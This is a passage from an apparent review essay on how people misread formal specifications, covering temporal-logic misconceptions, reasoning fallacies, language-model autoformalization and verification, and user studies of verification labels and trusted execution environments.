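The last group explained their reasoning aloud, which helped the researchers separate real misconceptions from slips. One common misconception was about "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought at some point that red could stay on forever. Others thought red had to go off when green came on, which LTL doesn't require. Experts can get "until" wrong too. The appendix to the preprint by Hurley and colleagues defines it with its two parts swapped, although their experiment didn't use "until".

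Another misconception is more worrying for anyone who relies on readers to catch mistakes. An LTL formula with no "always" in front applies only to the first state. If an engineer writes "wet implies slow" for the warehouse robot, the robot must be slow if the floor is wet at the start, but can move at any speed if someone mops the floor a minute later. The engineer should have written "always (wet implies slow)". Leaving out an "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. When people read formulas, they more often added an "always" that wasn't there. A reviewer who makes the second error won't notice that an engineer has made the first, because both will wrongly think the formula applies to every state.

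Even researchers struggled to write "the red light is on in exactly one state" in linear temporal logic (LTL). Several wrote a formula meaning that red is on at some point and off at every point after that, which allows the light to flash many times before it goes off for good. They seem to have read "eventually" as meaning the first time red is on, but in LTL it can refer to any time.

Greenman and colleagues gave people no software for checking formulas and no real system to think about, and they acknowledge that people might do better with both. But they point out that software won't catch every misconception. If an engineer builds the same mistake into the system and the formula, the two will match, so the check will succeed.

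Together with the capture-the-flag results, these figures suggest that translating the formula is the smaller part of the problem. People with some training could usually say what a short formula meant, but most people in the game could not reliably say what a specification allowed. This is the distinction drawn earlier for the stopping theorem, between repeating a statement and predicting behaviour in a new case.

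### Reasoning from "if"

Some errors in reading specifications are unrelated to time. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reports four experiments with 120 people who knew Z, a notation that describes a system's data and operations using sets and logic. Participants had used Z for nearly five years on average, and almost all had studied formal logic. The experiments tested whether they made the same errors with formal statements that psychologists had long observed with ordinary sentences. An earlier report by the same researchers, *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (1996), had suggested that they did.

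One of their questions described a nuclear reactor and a program that reports the reactor's status as not OK if the coolant is above its maximum temperature. Participants were asked what they could conclude about the temperature when the status was not OK. The correct answer is "nothing", because the program might report a problem for some other reason. Concluding that the coolant is too hot is a fallacy known as affirming the consequent, which up to 45% of participants committed on some questions.

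In the experiment on "if" statements, participants drew the simplest inference, from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", correctly 98% of the time. They did worst, at 73%, when p was false. Nothing follows about q in that case, but many concluded that q must be false too, a fallacy known as denying the antecedent.

Both fallacies matter for guarantees, because every guarantee is conditional. If the floor is dry enough and the other assumptions hold, the robot stops in time. A supervisor who denies the antecedent will conclude from a wet floor that the robot will crash. One who affirms the consequent will see the robot stop in time and conclude that the floor must be dry enough. The second mistake is more dangerous, since a robot that happens to react quickly could stop safely on a wet floor for weeks.

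Vinter and colleagues also note that several people often chose the same wrong answer. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of specification into English. Teams usually try to catch errors by having several people review a document, but this works poorly when the reviewers tend to make the same errors.

### Structured English

Another option is to write specifications in English and give every permitted phrase an exact formal meaning. Engineers in the car industry already do this with "pattern languages", which supply sentences such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". The engineers replace R and S with specific conditions, and a computer can check the resulting sentence as it would check a formula.

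In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested how well people understand one such language, HanforPL. They analysed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. For each of 17 sentences, participants looked at four diagrams showing when R and S were true and said whether the behaviour in each diagram satisfied the sentence.

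People with no training in the language got 75% right and people with some training got 79%, not a significant difference. Experience in requirements engineering didn't significantly help either. Experience in formal logic did, with a correlation of 0.65 between experience and score, even though the language was meant to spare people from learning logic.

Results varied greatly between phrases. Almost everyone understood "R holds", but only 11% to 17% correctly answered some questions about "once R becomes satisfied". People had trouble when R was already true at the start of the diagram. Most treated it as having just become true, apparently because they imagined an earlier time when it was false, but the formal meaning requires R to change from false to true. Many people also rejected cases in which R and S became true together, although "after at most 1 second" formally includes a delay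 of zero. They seem to have thought that R caused S and expected the cause to come first.

The designers had also made a mistake by giving one phrase two meanings. On its own, "R holds after at most d seconds" means that R stays true from then on, but in a sentence that begins with "if", it means only that R becomes true for a while. They noticed this while preparing the study and left it in to see how people would interpret it. About 90% understood the version with "if", and 53% understood the version without it.

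Henkel and colleagues consider the results favourable, with some justification. They deliberately chose many questions about edge cases, so the scores understate how well people understand the sentences that companies use most. They can also fix many of the problems by adding words such as "immediately" or "persistently". But familiar words, unlike symbols, can mislead readers who assume they already know what the words mean. Greenman and colleagues saw this in Electrum, a modelling language that used "after" to mean "in the next state". Some students wrote "red after green", as one would in English, and the software accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. In the next version of the course, the operator was called "next_state".

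### Explaining a failed check

A model checker is a program that searches a system's possible runs for one that breaks the specification. Such a run is called a counterexample, and it is what people in the capture-the-flag game failed to find for themselves. But the model checker typically outputs the counterexample as a long list of variables and their values, and engineers have to work out what went wrong.

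Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 engineers at the car-parts manufacturer Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. Formal notation was hard to understand for 44% of them and easy for 34%. Among the 11 who rated themselves as experts in formal methods, five found it hard and three easy. Nearly three quarters of all the engineers said it was hard to identify specifications that contradict each other.

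In a test, thirteen engineers then looked at a model checker's raw output for an airbag system, with the inconsistent parts highlighted. Later they looked at an explanation of a fault in a power-steering system. The explanation named the components involved, restated the conflicting requirements in structured English, and showed when a variable had the wrong value and what the value should have been.

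Four of the 13 engineers identified all the inconsistent specifications with the raw output, and nine did with the explanation. This comparison overstates the benefit of the explanation, which more or less told people the answer. The number who could propose a correct repair is a better measure, and it also rose from four to nine. The improvement is more impressive because the engineers said the power-steering system, which they saw with the explanation, was harder than the airbag. But everyone saw the explanation second, after practising on the airbag, and there was no control group to show how much of the improvement came from practice.

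Researchers are also working on more precise explanations. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes how to find a smallest set of facts about a run that is enough to break a rule. Suppose the rule is that whenever a robot's battery is low, the robot charges in the next step. If the battery is low in the last step of a run, that fact alone breaks the rule, because the robot has no next step in which to charge. An engineer could then ignore the rest of the run.

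Explanations of this kind help only after a check has failed. If the warehouse robot's formula should have covered more than a minute, no check will fail because of that mistake, so someone still has to read the specification to find it.

### How far the results carry

Defenders of formal specifications can fairly object that these tasks were artificial and the training was brief. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments were new to the game, had a single session to learn it, and stood to lose only a few dollars. Siu and colleagues decline to predict from their results how people would perform with real robots, and they add that experts in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. But the game was also much simpler than a warehouse, since the opponents never moved and "winning" had an exact definition, which "safe" usually lacks. More training of the usual kind may not be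 enough either. The students Greenman and colleagues tested in 2021 still got nearly half of their formulas wrong after four lectures, a lab and two assignments.

The data give more support to the reply that familiarity helps. Familiarity helped in the first capture-the-flag experiment, and the effect was much stronger among readers of structured English. Researchers made fewer errors with LTL than students did, and people with more years of experience with Z drew more correct inferences. Hurley and colleagues found no such effect, but only seven of their participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Long experience therefore seems to make people better readers of specifications. Certifiers could acquire that experience, but a warehouse supervisor won't. The benefit also has to be weighed against the expert participants' confidence in their wrong answers.

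A third reply is that engineers would do better on systems they know. This is plausible, because an engineer who has watched robots skid will think of wet floors without being asked. None of these experiments tested it directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the experiment on "if" statements, Vinter and colleagues found that people reasoned better about realistic systems such as reactors than about coloured shapes (90% versus 79%). In their other experiments, people often did better with the shapes. Knowing the real system can mislead readers, who may assume that the specification rules out whatever they know to be dangerous.

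Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson offer weak evidence against the third reply in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*. They gave specifications of aerospace systems to six graduate students in aeronautics and six in computer science, expecting knowledge of aircraft to help. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the computer scientists finished in roughly three hours and the aeronautics students in almost four. Familiarity with the notation seemed to matter more than familiarity with aircraft, though the study had only twelve students and did not formally time them.

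The same researchers report that engineers do not trust the analysis of a model "that they cannot personally validate". They base this on years of working with engineers rather than on an experiment, but it fits the Bosch engineers' complaints. The distrust is reasonable, and VIPER's buyers should have shared it. If engineers can't read a specification, a sound proof may not persuade them, and they can't tell the developers what the specification omits, though they are the people best placed to notice.

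Developers who choose a notation by asking engineers what they prefer may win the engineers' trust without helping them find more mistakes. Nine of the twelve students ranked tables as the most readable way to write complex conditions, and seven ranked logical formulas as the least readable. All twelve also said that specifications with nested groups of states were easier to read than flat ones, but half of them misread the nested versions without realising it and made errors they didn't make with the flat ones.

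## Using language models to translate between formal statements and plain language

A supervisor who can't read temporal logic could ask a language model to put a formula into ordinary words. Language models can also turn ordinary sentences into formulas, a task researchers call autoformalization. People need autoformalization when they know what they want a system to do but can't write the specification, and they need the reverse when they are asked whether a finished specification is right.

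Translation removes the unfamiliar symbols, but people still have to work out what a specification allows. That was the main difficulty in the capture-the-flag experiments, where accuracy was 45% and 65%. Translation also creates a new problem, because someone has to check that it is accurate and the people who need it can't compare it with the original.

### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose the warehouse supervisor types "the robot must stop when someone is near", and a model takes "near" to mean within two metres. Let p be the distance to the nearest person and v the robot's speed. A strict translation is

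G ((p < 2) → (v = 0))

where the arrow means "if … then" and G without an interval means "at every moment". Whenever a person is within two metres, the robot must be stationary. A looser translation is

G ((p < 2) → F[0,1.5] (v = 0))

which requires only that whenever a person is within two metres, the robot is stationary at some moment in the next second and a half.

A worker might step out from between two shelves, a metre to the side of the moving robot. If the robot brakes, stops a second and a half later, and waits for the worker to leave, it breaks the strict formula but satisfies the loose one, and the supervisor would probably be content. But the loose formula also allows something the supervisor surely wouldn't accept, which is for the robot to edge forward, halting for an instant once a second, while the worker stays to tie a shoelace.

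So neither formula is right. The supervisor wants the robot to stop within a second and a half and stay still until the person has moved away, which is more than the loose formula requires and less than the strict one does. Enforcing the strict formula would be safe but would severely restrict the robot's movement. Its sensor reaches 2.5 m, so the robot would have half a metre to stop, which limits it to about 0.73 m/s even if everyone stands still in plain view. Where workers can step out from between the shelves, it couldn't move at all.

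*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) builds a method on this kind of ordering. A formula is safe to enforce if it is at least as strict as the intention, and other people can safely rely on it if it is no stricter. In the paper's program, a language model writes several candidate formulas and a logic solver sorts them by strictness. A model then compares neighbouring candidates and judges whether the extra cases that the weaker one allows still fit the original sentence. A formula also captures the cases that remain in dispute, so the program can describe exactly which situations somebody needs to decide about.

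One example is an Amazon rule that all "methods" of a web interface must have logging enabled. Ten candidate formulas differed on whether an interface with no methods complies. Seven accepted it, including the four that formed the largest group of equivalent formulas. The other three required at least one method with logging. Amazon treats an interface with no methods as a violation, so choosing the most common meaning would have produced a specification that allows violations.

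### From a policy document to rules, and back

Amazon Web Services sells a service that carries out the whole process for company policies. A company uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy. The service turns it into logical rules and uses them to check a chatbot's answers to customers, though meaning can be lost at each step. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the service, and a later version with the same title (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the results.

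1. **The draft.** The people who write a policy leave some questions open without noticing. The airline's policy told passengers that they might get a refund if their flight was at least five hours late. It didn't make clear whether this included passengers who took the flight anyway.
2. **The formal version.** The service cuts the document into passages, and a model writes variables and rules for each. A program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Cutting up the document can separate a rule from its exceptions. The airline's policy begins by refusing refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions. The model wrote the refusal as a rule without exceptions, which contradicted another rule granting refunds to people who were denied boarding.
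3. **The paraphrase and the tests.** The service shows the rules to an expert in English sentences built from fixed templates. Its designers avoided free paraphrase by a language model because the model might invent something. The templates preserve the logic, but readers still depend on the model's descriptions of the variables. The expert can also supply questions with expected answers, or look at test cases that a solver generates from the rules.
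4. **The correction.** The expert edits the rules or comments on them in plain English. In the latter case a model rewrites the rules, and this is another translation that somebody should check.

An and colleagues consider carefully inspecting every rule a strong check, but admit that this is hard when there are many complicated rules. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At a minute per rule, a reviewer would need more than 24 hours, not counting the time to consider how the rules interact.

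In the airline case, several person-hours of vetting reduced the number of wrong answers the service approved from two to none on 62 test questions, and raised the share of correct answers it approved from 25% to 45.5%. The test was small, and the experts had held out only about a third of the questions while they revised the rules. Still, much of what they fixed was ambiguity in the policy, which greater skill at logic would not have resolved.

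### How often the translations are wrong

An and colleagues also tested the service without human vetting, on 1,689 decisions about answers to questions on policy documents. They report 99.4% "soundness", meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were approvals of wrong answers. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and theirs approved only 15% of the correct answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, ten (5.6%) were wrong.

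An and colleagues publish both figures, and both are accurate. They prefer the 99.4% because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often requests lead to wrongful approvals. But a customer looking at an approved answer needs the other figure, and could easily mistake "99% sound" for it.

The service rarely approves wrong answers, partly because it translates each answer three times and approves it only if all three translations agree. With a single translation, it wrongly approved 27 answers instead of ten, but it also approved 28% of the correct ones.

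*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that more than 90% of translations into temporal logic are grammatically correct, but between 44% and 86% have the right meaning, depending on how the translation system handles ambiguity. Software catches errors in a formula's grammar but not in its meaning, so a model checker can correctly prove that a system meets a specification that differs from what people intended.

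*ReasonSTL* (2026) reports that a small model with special training translated English sentences into signal temporal logic with 51% accuracy and Chinese ones with 47%. The test counted a formula as correct only if it closely matched the reference answer, so it probably rejected some correct formulas that were written differently. The researchers therefore also had people check 100 cases in each language.

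*NeuroSTAR* (2026), by contrast, reports scores of 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets of sentences. Its developers had several models propose formulas, compared the formulas' meanings, and used the differences to guide revisions. They had removed 48% of the existing test data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The high scores therefore show how well a system can translate sentences with one clear meaning, and the filter might have removed the warehouse supervisor's sentence.

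Newer models will presumably make fewer mistakes, but better translation can't fully resolve ambiguity. The sentence "the robot must stop when someone is near" leaves open whether the robot may edge forward afterwards. A model can guess the answer from context or ask the supervisor.

Disagreement between candidate formulas is a useful sign that the model should ask for clarification. Acar and Goldweber tested their method on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud, and for 44 of them every candidate had the same meaning. In the other 20 cases, choosing the most popular meaning gave a specification that was too weak five times. Their method never did, according to an expert who deployed real configurations to see what each rule permitted. When they removed the ordering from their method and asked the model about each candidate formula as a whole, it accepted a formula that was too weak in five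 cases and rejected every candidate in six more. Models seem to answer narrow questions about particular differences more reliably.

Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Acar and Goldweber used one model to write the formulas, judge them and audit the results. They acknowledge that the model could misread a sentence the same way each time. In a larger test of 152 statements, they confirmed that three selections were too weak. They inspected only the cases the model had flagged, so there may be more.

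Translating the formula back into English is a popular safeguard with the same weakness. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) instructs a model to describe a formula literally, without adding or omitting anything, and then has a model compare the description with the original sentence. The first model might describe the loose robot formula as "whenever someone is within two metres, the robot stops within a second and a half". This seems to match the original sentence, but the word "stops" restores an ambiguity that the formula had removed. The formula requires the robot to be stationary only for an instant, while most people would take "stops" to mean that it stays stopped.

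### When people check the translation

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head. Lahiri uses the title phrase to mean turning informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check, from a few tests to a complete formal description. If someone asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if they meant to discard every repeated number, 1, 3, 4. If they are shown both results, they can say which one they meant without reading any formal logic.

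But users and experts also miss flaws in specifications. Lahiri describes a language model's specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct results and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

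Few studies have asked people to judge such translations, and fewer have measured whether people catch the wrong ones. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, ran one of the most encouraging, with 15 programmers. For each of three tasks, participants had to find the correct program, if there was one, among several that a model had written. They used a different assistant each time:

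| What participants did before choosing a program | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw all five programs | 40% |
| Judged whether two example results were right | 84% |
| Supplied the right results for two examples themselves | 64% |

The assistants that used examples removed every program that disagreed with the participant's answers, so participants had fewer programs to compare. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant.

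One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it. A wrong answer makes the assistant permanently remove all the correct programs.

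Examples could also help the warehouse supervisor, who needs no knowledge of logic to judge the shoelace case. But the assistant chooses examples on which the candidate programs disagree. If every candidate allowed the robot to edge forward, the assistant would have no reason to ask the supervisor about that movement.

People do much worse when they judge a general statement. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result is acceptable. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For a function that returns the common elements of two lists, like Lahiri's example, 92% judged the correct assertion correctly, but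 only 10% recognised that the incorrect one was wrong. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

The experiment also tested plain-English comments explaining the assertions, the kind of help that back-translation offers. The comments brought no overall improvement, even when they were exact. Comments that left out part of the assertion were worse than exact ones, and they made people more confident than having no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 on a five-point scale). An incomplete paraphrase of a guarantee could likewise make an operator surer of it without telling them more about it.

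These two experiments suggest showing people particular cases instead of paraphrases, though they involved different tasks and nobody has compared the methods directly. More precise summaries may also work. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access rules for cloud systems fluently but can't reason about them precisely enough. Their tool first works out mathematically which requests a policy allows, and uses a language model only to simplify the description. On the hardest part of the task in a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

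Other studies collected people's opinions. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how understandable and accurate program specifications were. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people rated descriptions of software behaviour that models had derived from food-safety law, and judged only three descriptions implausible. Given the programmers' results, a favourable rating is weak evidence that a specification is correct.

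Many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does so because its formulas can use different names for the same thing, which rules out a simple logical comparison. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats checking by non-experts as a central problem and discusses turning formulas into timelines. A timeline might show the supervisor that the formula only requires the robot to halt for an instant. But none of the experiments described here tested people who operate a physical machine, so we don't know how well operators would catch a mistranslated safety rule.

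### Why the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check

Mathematicians recently trusted a formal proof that hardly anyone could read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof".

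The computer could check the proof, so its style didn't matter. Alpöge conceded that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. But people had to check that the final theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier.

That was manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians had already agreed on its formal version. The statement is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding it to Mathlib, along with the theory of the functions involved. They used that theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which gave them a chance to notice any wrong definitions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that when Alpöge's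 proof appeared, checkers used two comparison tools to confirm that its statement was identical to the one in Mathlib.

A few specifications for software come close to this. Everyone agrees on what it means to sort a list, and anyone can compare a public encryption standard with its formal version. Even so, Symbolic Software reported two errors in Cryspen's formal version of such a standard. The airline's refund policy had no agreed formal version, and its writers had left open whether a passenger who flew could claim for a delay. The warehouse supervisor's rule is as short as the Riemann hypothesis, but the supervisor may never have considered whether the robot can edge past a worker who is tying a shoelace.

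## Labels, icons and short explanations

The people who collect goods from the warehouse robot's shelves will probably never see its specification, even in plain English. They may see a sticker that says "provably safe", or hear two sentences about the robot on their first day. Most people learn about a guarantee this way, and they fill in the rest from what they already believe about mathematics, companies and computers.

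Some readers think the guarantee covers more than it does (over-attribution), and others think it covers less or nothing at all (disbelief). Researchers have found both errors, mostly among consumers deciding whether to trust a product with their data. These consumers were users rather than operators and faced no physical danger, but the wordings they saw are much like the ones operators get.

### "Mathematically correct"

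A password manager generates passwords and stores them in an encrypted vault, which the user opens with one primary password. Researchers have verified parts of such programs, notably the generation of random passwords. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) investigated what ordinary people think of such verification.

The researchers first interviewed 15 people. Ten of them tried a version of the password manager Bitwarden with a green icon next to each feature that developers could verify: the vault, the box for the primary password, the password generator and the clipboard settings. When asked what the icon meant, five of the ten mentioned formal verification. The other five said something about security, for example that their passwords were safe. Six correctly named the generator and the storage as verified features,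 one didn't know, and three thought the whole password manager was verified. One of these three explained, "I saw the icon in several places".

The icon marked what was verified and the rest was left unmarked, so several icons in one program looked like approval of the whole program. The researchers had also chosen green for the icon because people in English-speaking countries associate it with safety, which may be why half the participants took the icon to mean "safe".

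The researchers then surveyed 200 people online. They called the product "mathematically correct" instead of using the term "formal verification", and explained that this meant its features were "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". Participants said whether mathematical correctness and six other factors would make them more willing to use the product.

| Factor | Agreed that it would make them more willing |
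|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a familiar, trustworthy company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| Has support materials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to find out whether people would agree to anything that sounded good, and more than three quarters did. Mathematical correctness scored only ten points higher than this imaginary certificate, and most of the differences between factors were not statistically significant. The description also called the features "trustworthy", which participants were supposed to judge for themselves. The 86.5% therefore shows that the phrase is appealing, but not that a proof would change which password manager people install, because every participant saw the same list and there was no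 comparison group.

The reasons people gave are more informative. Of those who liked the idea, 67 mentioned mathematics, including one who wrote "because mathematics doesn't lie". Over half of the respondents gave security as a reason. One expected the product to be harder to hack because it would create more secure passwords. The phrase "mathematically correct" could refer to a proof that attackers can't predict the passwords, which would support that expectation, or to a proof only that the passwords are as long as the user requested, which wouldn't.

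Participants also read about eight failures and said whether each would make them stop using a password manager. Nearly all (96%) would stop if an attacker got into the vault, and 92.5% if an attacker could predict the generated passwords. Only 54.5% would stop if the generator ignored a request to include numbers. Yet for a simple example of a verified feature in an earlier questionnaire, the researchers described a generator whose passwords always meet the minimum length. A customer who worries about the vault may be told, truthfully, that the product is "mathematically correct" when the proof covers a different feature.

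Carreira (2026), in *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies*, calls this over-attribution and argues that the phrase both appeals to people and misleads them because they already associate mathematics with certainty. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about what the proof covered, and someone who gives "security" as a reason may still know that the proof has limits. In the only direct count, three of ten people thought the whole product was verified, which is too small a sample to estimate how common the mistake is.

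### Twelve explanations of protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer, isolated by the hardware, where a program can work on data that other software on the machine can't read or change. Many Android phones use one to check the owner's PIN. A TEE can't stop authorised people from misusing the data or fix data that was wrong to begin with.

McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, began by analysing 36 published explanations of TEEs, from chip makers' websites to a Reddit post. They sorted the content into 14 themes, such as isolation and hardware (each in 23 explanations). None of the themes was a limitation, although a few of the texts mention one. Red Hat's, for example, says that a TEE can't guarantee that a program will be available. The researchers had already discarded two explanations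 as wrong or misleading, including a passage in the New York Times about data owners controlling how others use their data.

They then wrote their own explanations from interchangeable sentences:

- The first sentence called a TEE a technique for running programs securely. One version added that it uses a protected area of the physical computer, another that it works even if the rest of the computer is untrustworthy, and a third added nothing.
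- The second said that programs in a TEE are isolated, either "to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the program and data" or, in plainer words, so that only authorised people can see or change them.
- Half of the explanations had a third sentence, which said that the TEE protects the data even when other software on the computer behaves maliciously.

This gave twelve combinations. In a first survey, 469 people each read one of them along with two stories in which a TEE protected their data, one about a medical study and one about a smart-home device. They then judged ten statements for each story.

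| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public can access your data | False | 97% |
| An employee on an unrelated team can access it | False | 92% |
| A hacker could reach it through a bug in other software on the computer | False | 79% |
| A disgruntled employee could reach it by installing a malicious program | False | 81% |
| People on other projects who use the same computer can access it | False | 84% |
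| A member of the project team can access it | True | 87% |
| A mistake in collecting your data could make it incorrect | True | 82% |
| The team could later use it for something else | True | 70% |
| The TEE ensures that the project's results will be correct or useful | False | 61% |
| A member of the team could steal your data and sell it | True | 57% |

Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the first five questions, which were about what a TEE protects, and 71.5% of the last five, which were about what it doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. In one version of the smart-home story, barely half of the participants rejected the claim that a TEE ensures a company's new light bulbs will have features relevant to them. And although 87% knew that the team could access their data, many didn't conclude that someone on the team could steal it.

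McCall and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. People may find limits harder to understand than protections, or they may have remembered the protections from the text but had to infer most of the limits, since none of the twelve explanations stated one. The scoring could also contribute. The first five statements all describe somebody getting at the data, and all are false, so a person who thought that a TEE prevents every kind of harm would get full marks on them. The capture-the-flag experiment had a similar problem, because people who answered "valid" too readily did well on the valid specifications.

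The second survey helps to separate these possibilities, because some of its 497 participants learned only that a TEE protected their data. The others read one of three explanations of what a TEE is, all with the plain wording and the sentence about malicious software. The researchers also wrote a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) about how TEEs work, how anyone knows that they work correctly, and where people use them. A third of participants had to spend at least a minute on the FAQ, a third could choose whether to open it, and a third never saw it. The average scores for the same two sets of five questions follow.

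| Group in the second survey | Correct on what is protected | Correct on what is not |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 72% |
| One of the three explanations | 83–87% | 72–75% |
| No FAQ | 79% | 77% |
| Optional FAQ | 84% | 71% |
| Compulsory FAQ | 84% | 72% |

People who got no explanation did about equally well on both sets. From the explanations, people learned what a TEE protects but very little about what it doesn't, so most of the gap between the sets appeared only after people had read one. This supports the view that people mainly learned what was in the text.

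The FAQ may have done some harm. Without it, 70% of participants knew that a team member could steal and sell their data. With the compulsory FaQ this fell to 60%, and with the optional one to 55%. Only two of the declines on individual questions were statistically significant. The FAQ described processors, memory and cryptographic checks, but not the people who use the data. Perhaps the technical detail made the whole arrangement seem more secure, including the parts it did not cover. Similarly, programmers who read incomplete comments on assertions became more confident but no more accurate.

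The wording affected the answers to some questions. Among people whose explanation mentioned malicious software, 88% knew that a malicious program couldn't reach the data, compared with 74% of the others. The phrase about authorised people worked better than "confidentiality and integrity" on the question about unrelated employees (95% against 89%), but the difference was significant in only one of the four stories. The phrase about a protected area of the physical computer may have misled people. Of those who read it, 57% knew that a TEE doesn't ensure good results, compared with 66% of those whose first sentence added nothing. This difference was also significant in only one story.

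If people mostly learn what an explanation tells them, the obvious remedy is to tell them the limits. "Researchers who have permission to use your data could still sell it" is short and free of jargon, and would presumably raise the 57%. The study didn't test such a sentence, though it calls for more work on how to explain limitations.

### Why people were no more willing to sign up

Better explanations barely affected whether people were willing to take part in the medical study or buy the device. In each story of the first survey, 20% to 22% were definitely willing and 50% to 56% were maybe willing, and none of the wordings made a significant difference. In the second survey, neither the explanations nor the FAQ made a significant difference.

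The explanations did make people more confident in the TEE itself. In the second survey, 80% of those who had an explanation or an FAQ said the TEE made them feel their data would be safe, compared with 52% of those who had neither. But the information didn't make people more confident in the team handling their data. About half of each group said the team made them feel their data would be safe (51% with information, 54% without).

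Participants in the first survey also submitted 310 questions, and many of their worries fell outside the guarantee. They wanted to know what data the project would collect, how long it would keep the data, and whether the people with access might leak it. One asked a good question whose answer does not involve TEEs: "What kind of process ensures that the researchers will not share my data?"

A person who understands a TEE perfectly, but mainly fears that a researcher will sell their medical records, has no reason to change their mind. So the flat results don't show that the explanations failed. McCall and colleagues similarly note that some participants correctly realised that a TEE isn't enough to establish that their data is safe. A company that judges explanations by how many customers sign up could end up replacing an accurate explanation with a misleading one.

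The word "trusted" in the technology's name didn't help either. Engineers call a component "trusted" when the security of the system depends on it, which is closer to stating an assumption than to praising the component. Some participants took the word as advertising. One wrote that they distrusted the technology "especially with the words 'trusted environment'", and another compared the description to a stranger saying "trust me, bro".

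An earlier study by Musale and Lee found that people who understood TEEs were more comfortable with some kinds of data collection in the home. McCall and colleagues think their results differ because they asked about general willingness and safety, while Musale and Lee asked about specific conditions for sharing data. The people in the earlier study who understood TEEs may also have differed from those who didn't in other ways, such as how much they already liked technology.

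Carreira contrasts the two projects by saying that "mathematically correct" made people more willing but misled them, while the TEE explanations informed people without making them more willing. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured willingness differently. Respondents to the password survey said whether the phrase would make them more willing. The TEE surveys compared the willingness of people who had read different texts, which is a much harder test. If McCall and colleagues had simply asked people whether a TEE would make them more willing, many would probably have said yes.

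### Guarantees that people don't believe

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it. Client-server encryption protects the message only on its way to and from the company's computers, where the company can read it. Several popular messaging apps now offer end-to-end encryption, but many of their users don't believe it works.

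Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK for *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017). Fifty-seven couldn't distinguish the two kinds of encryption, so they couldn't know what the stronger kind adds. All but two thought no secure messaging tool could keep out an attacker with technical skills. One participant noted that even the Enigma machine had been broken in the Second World War.

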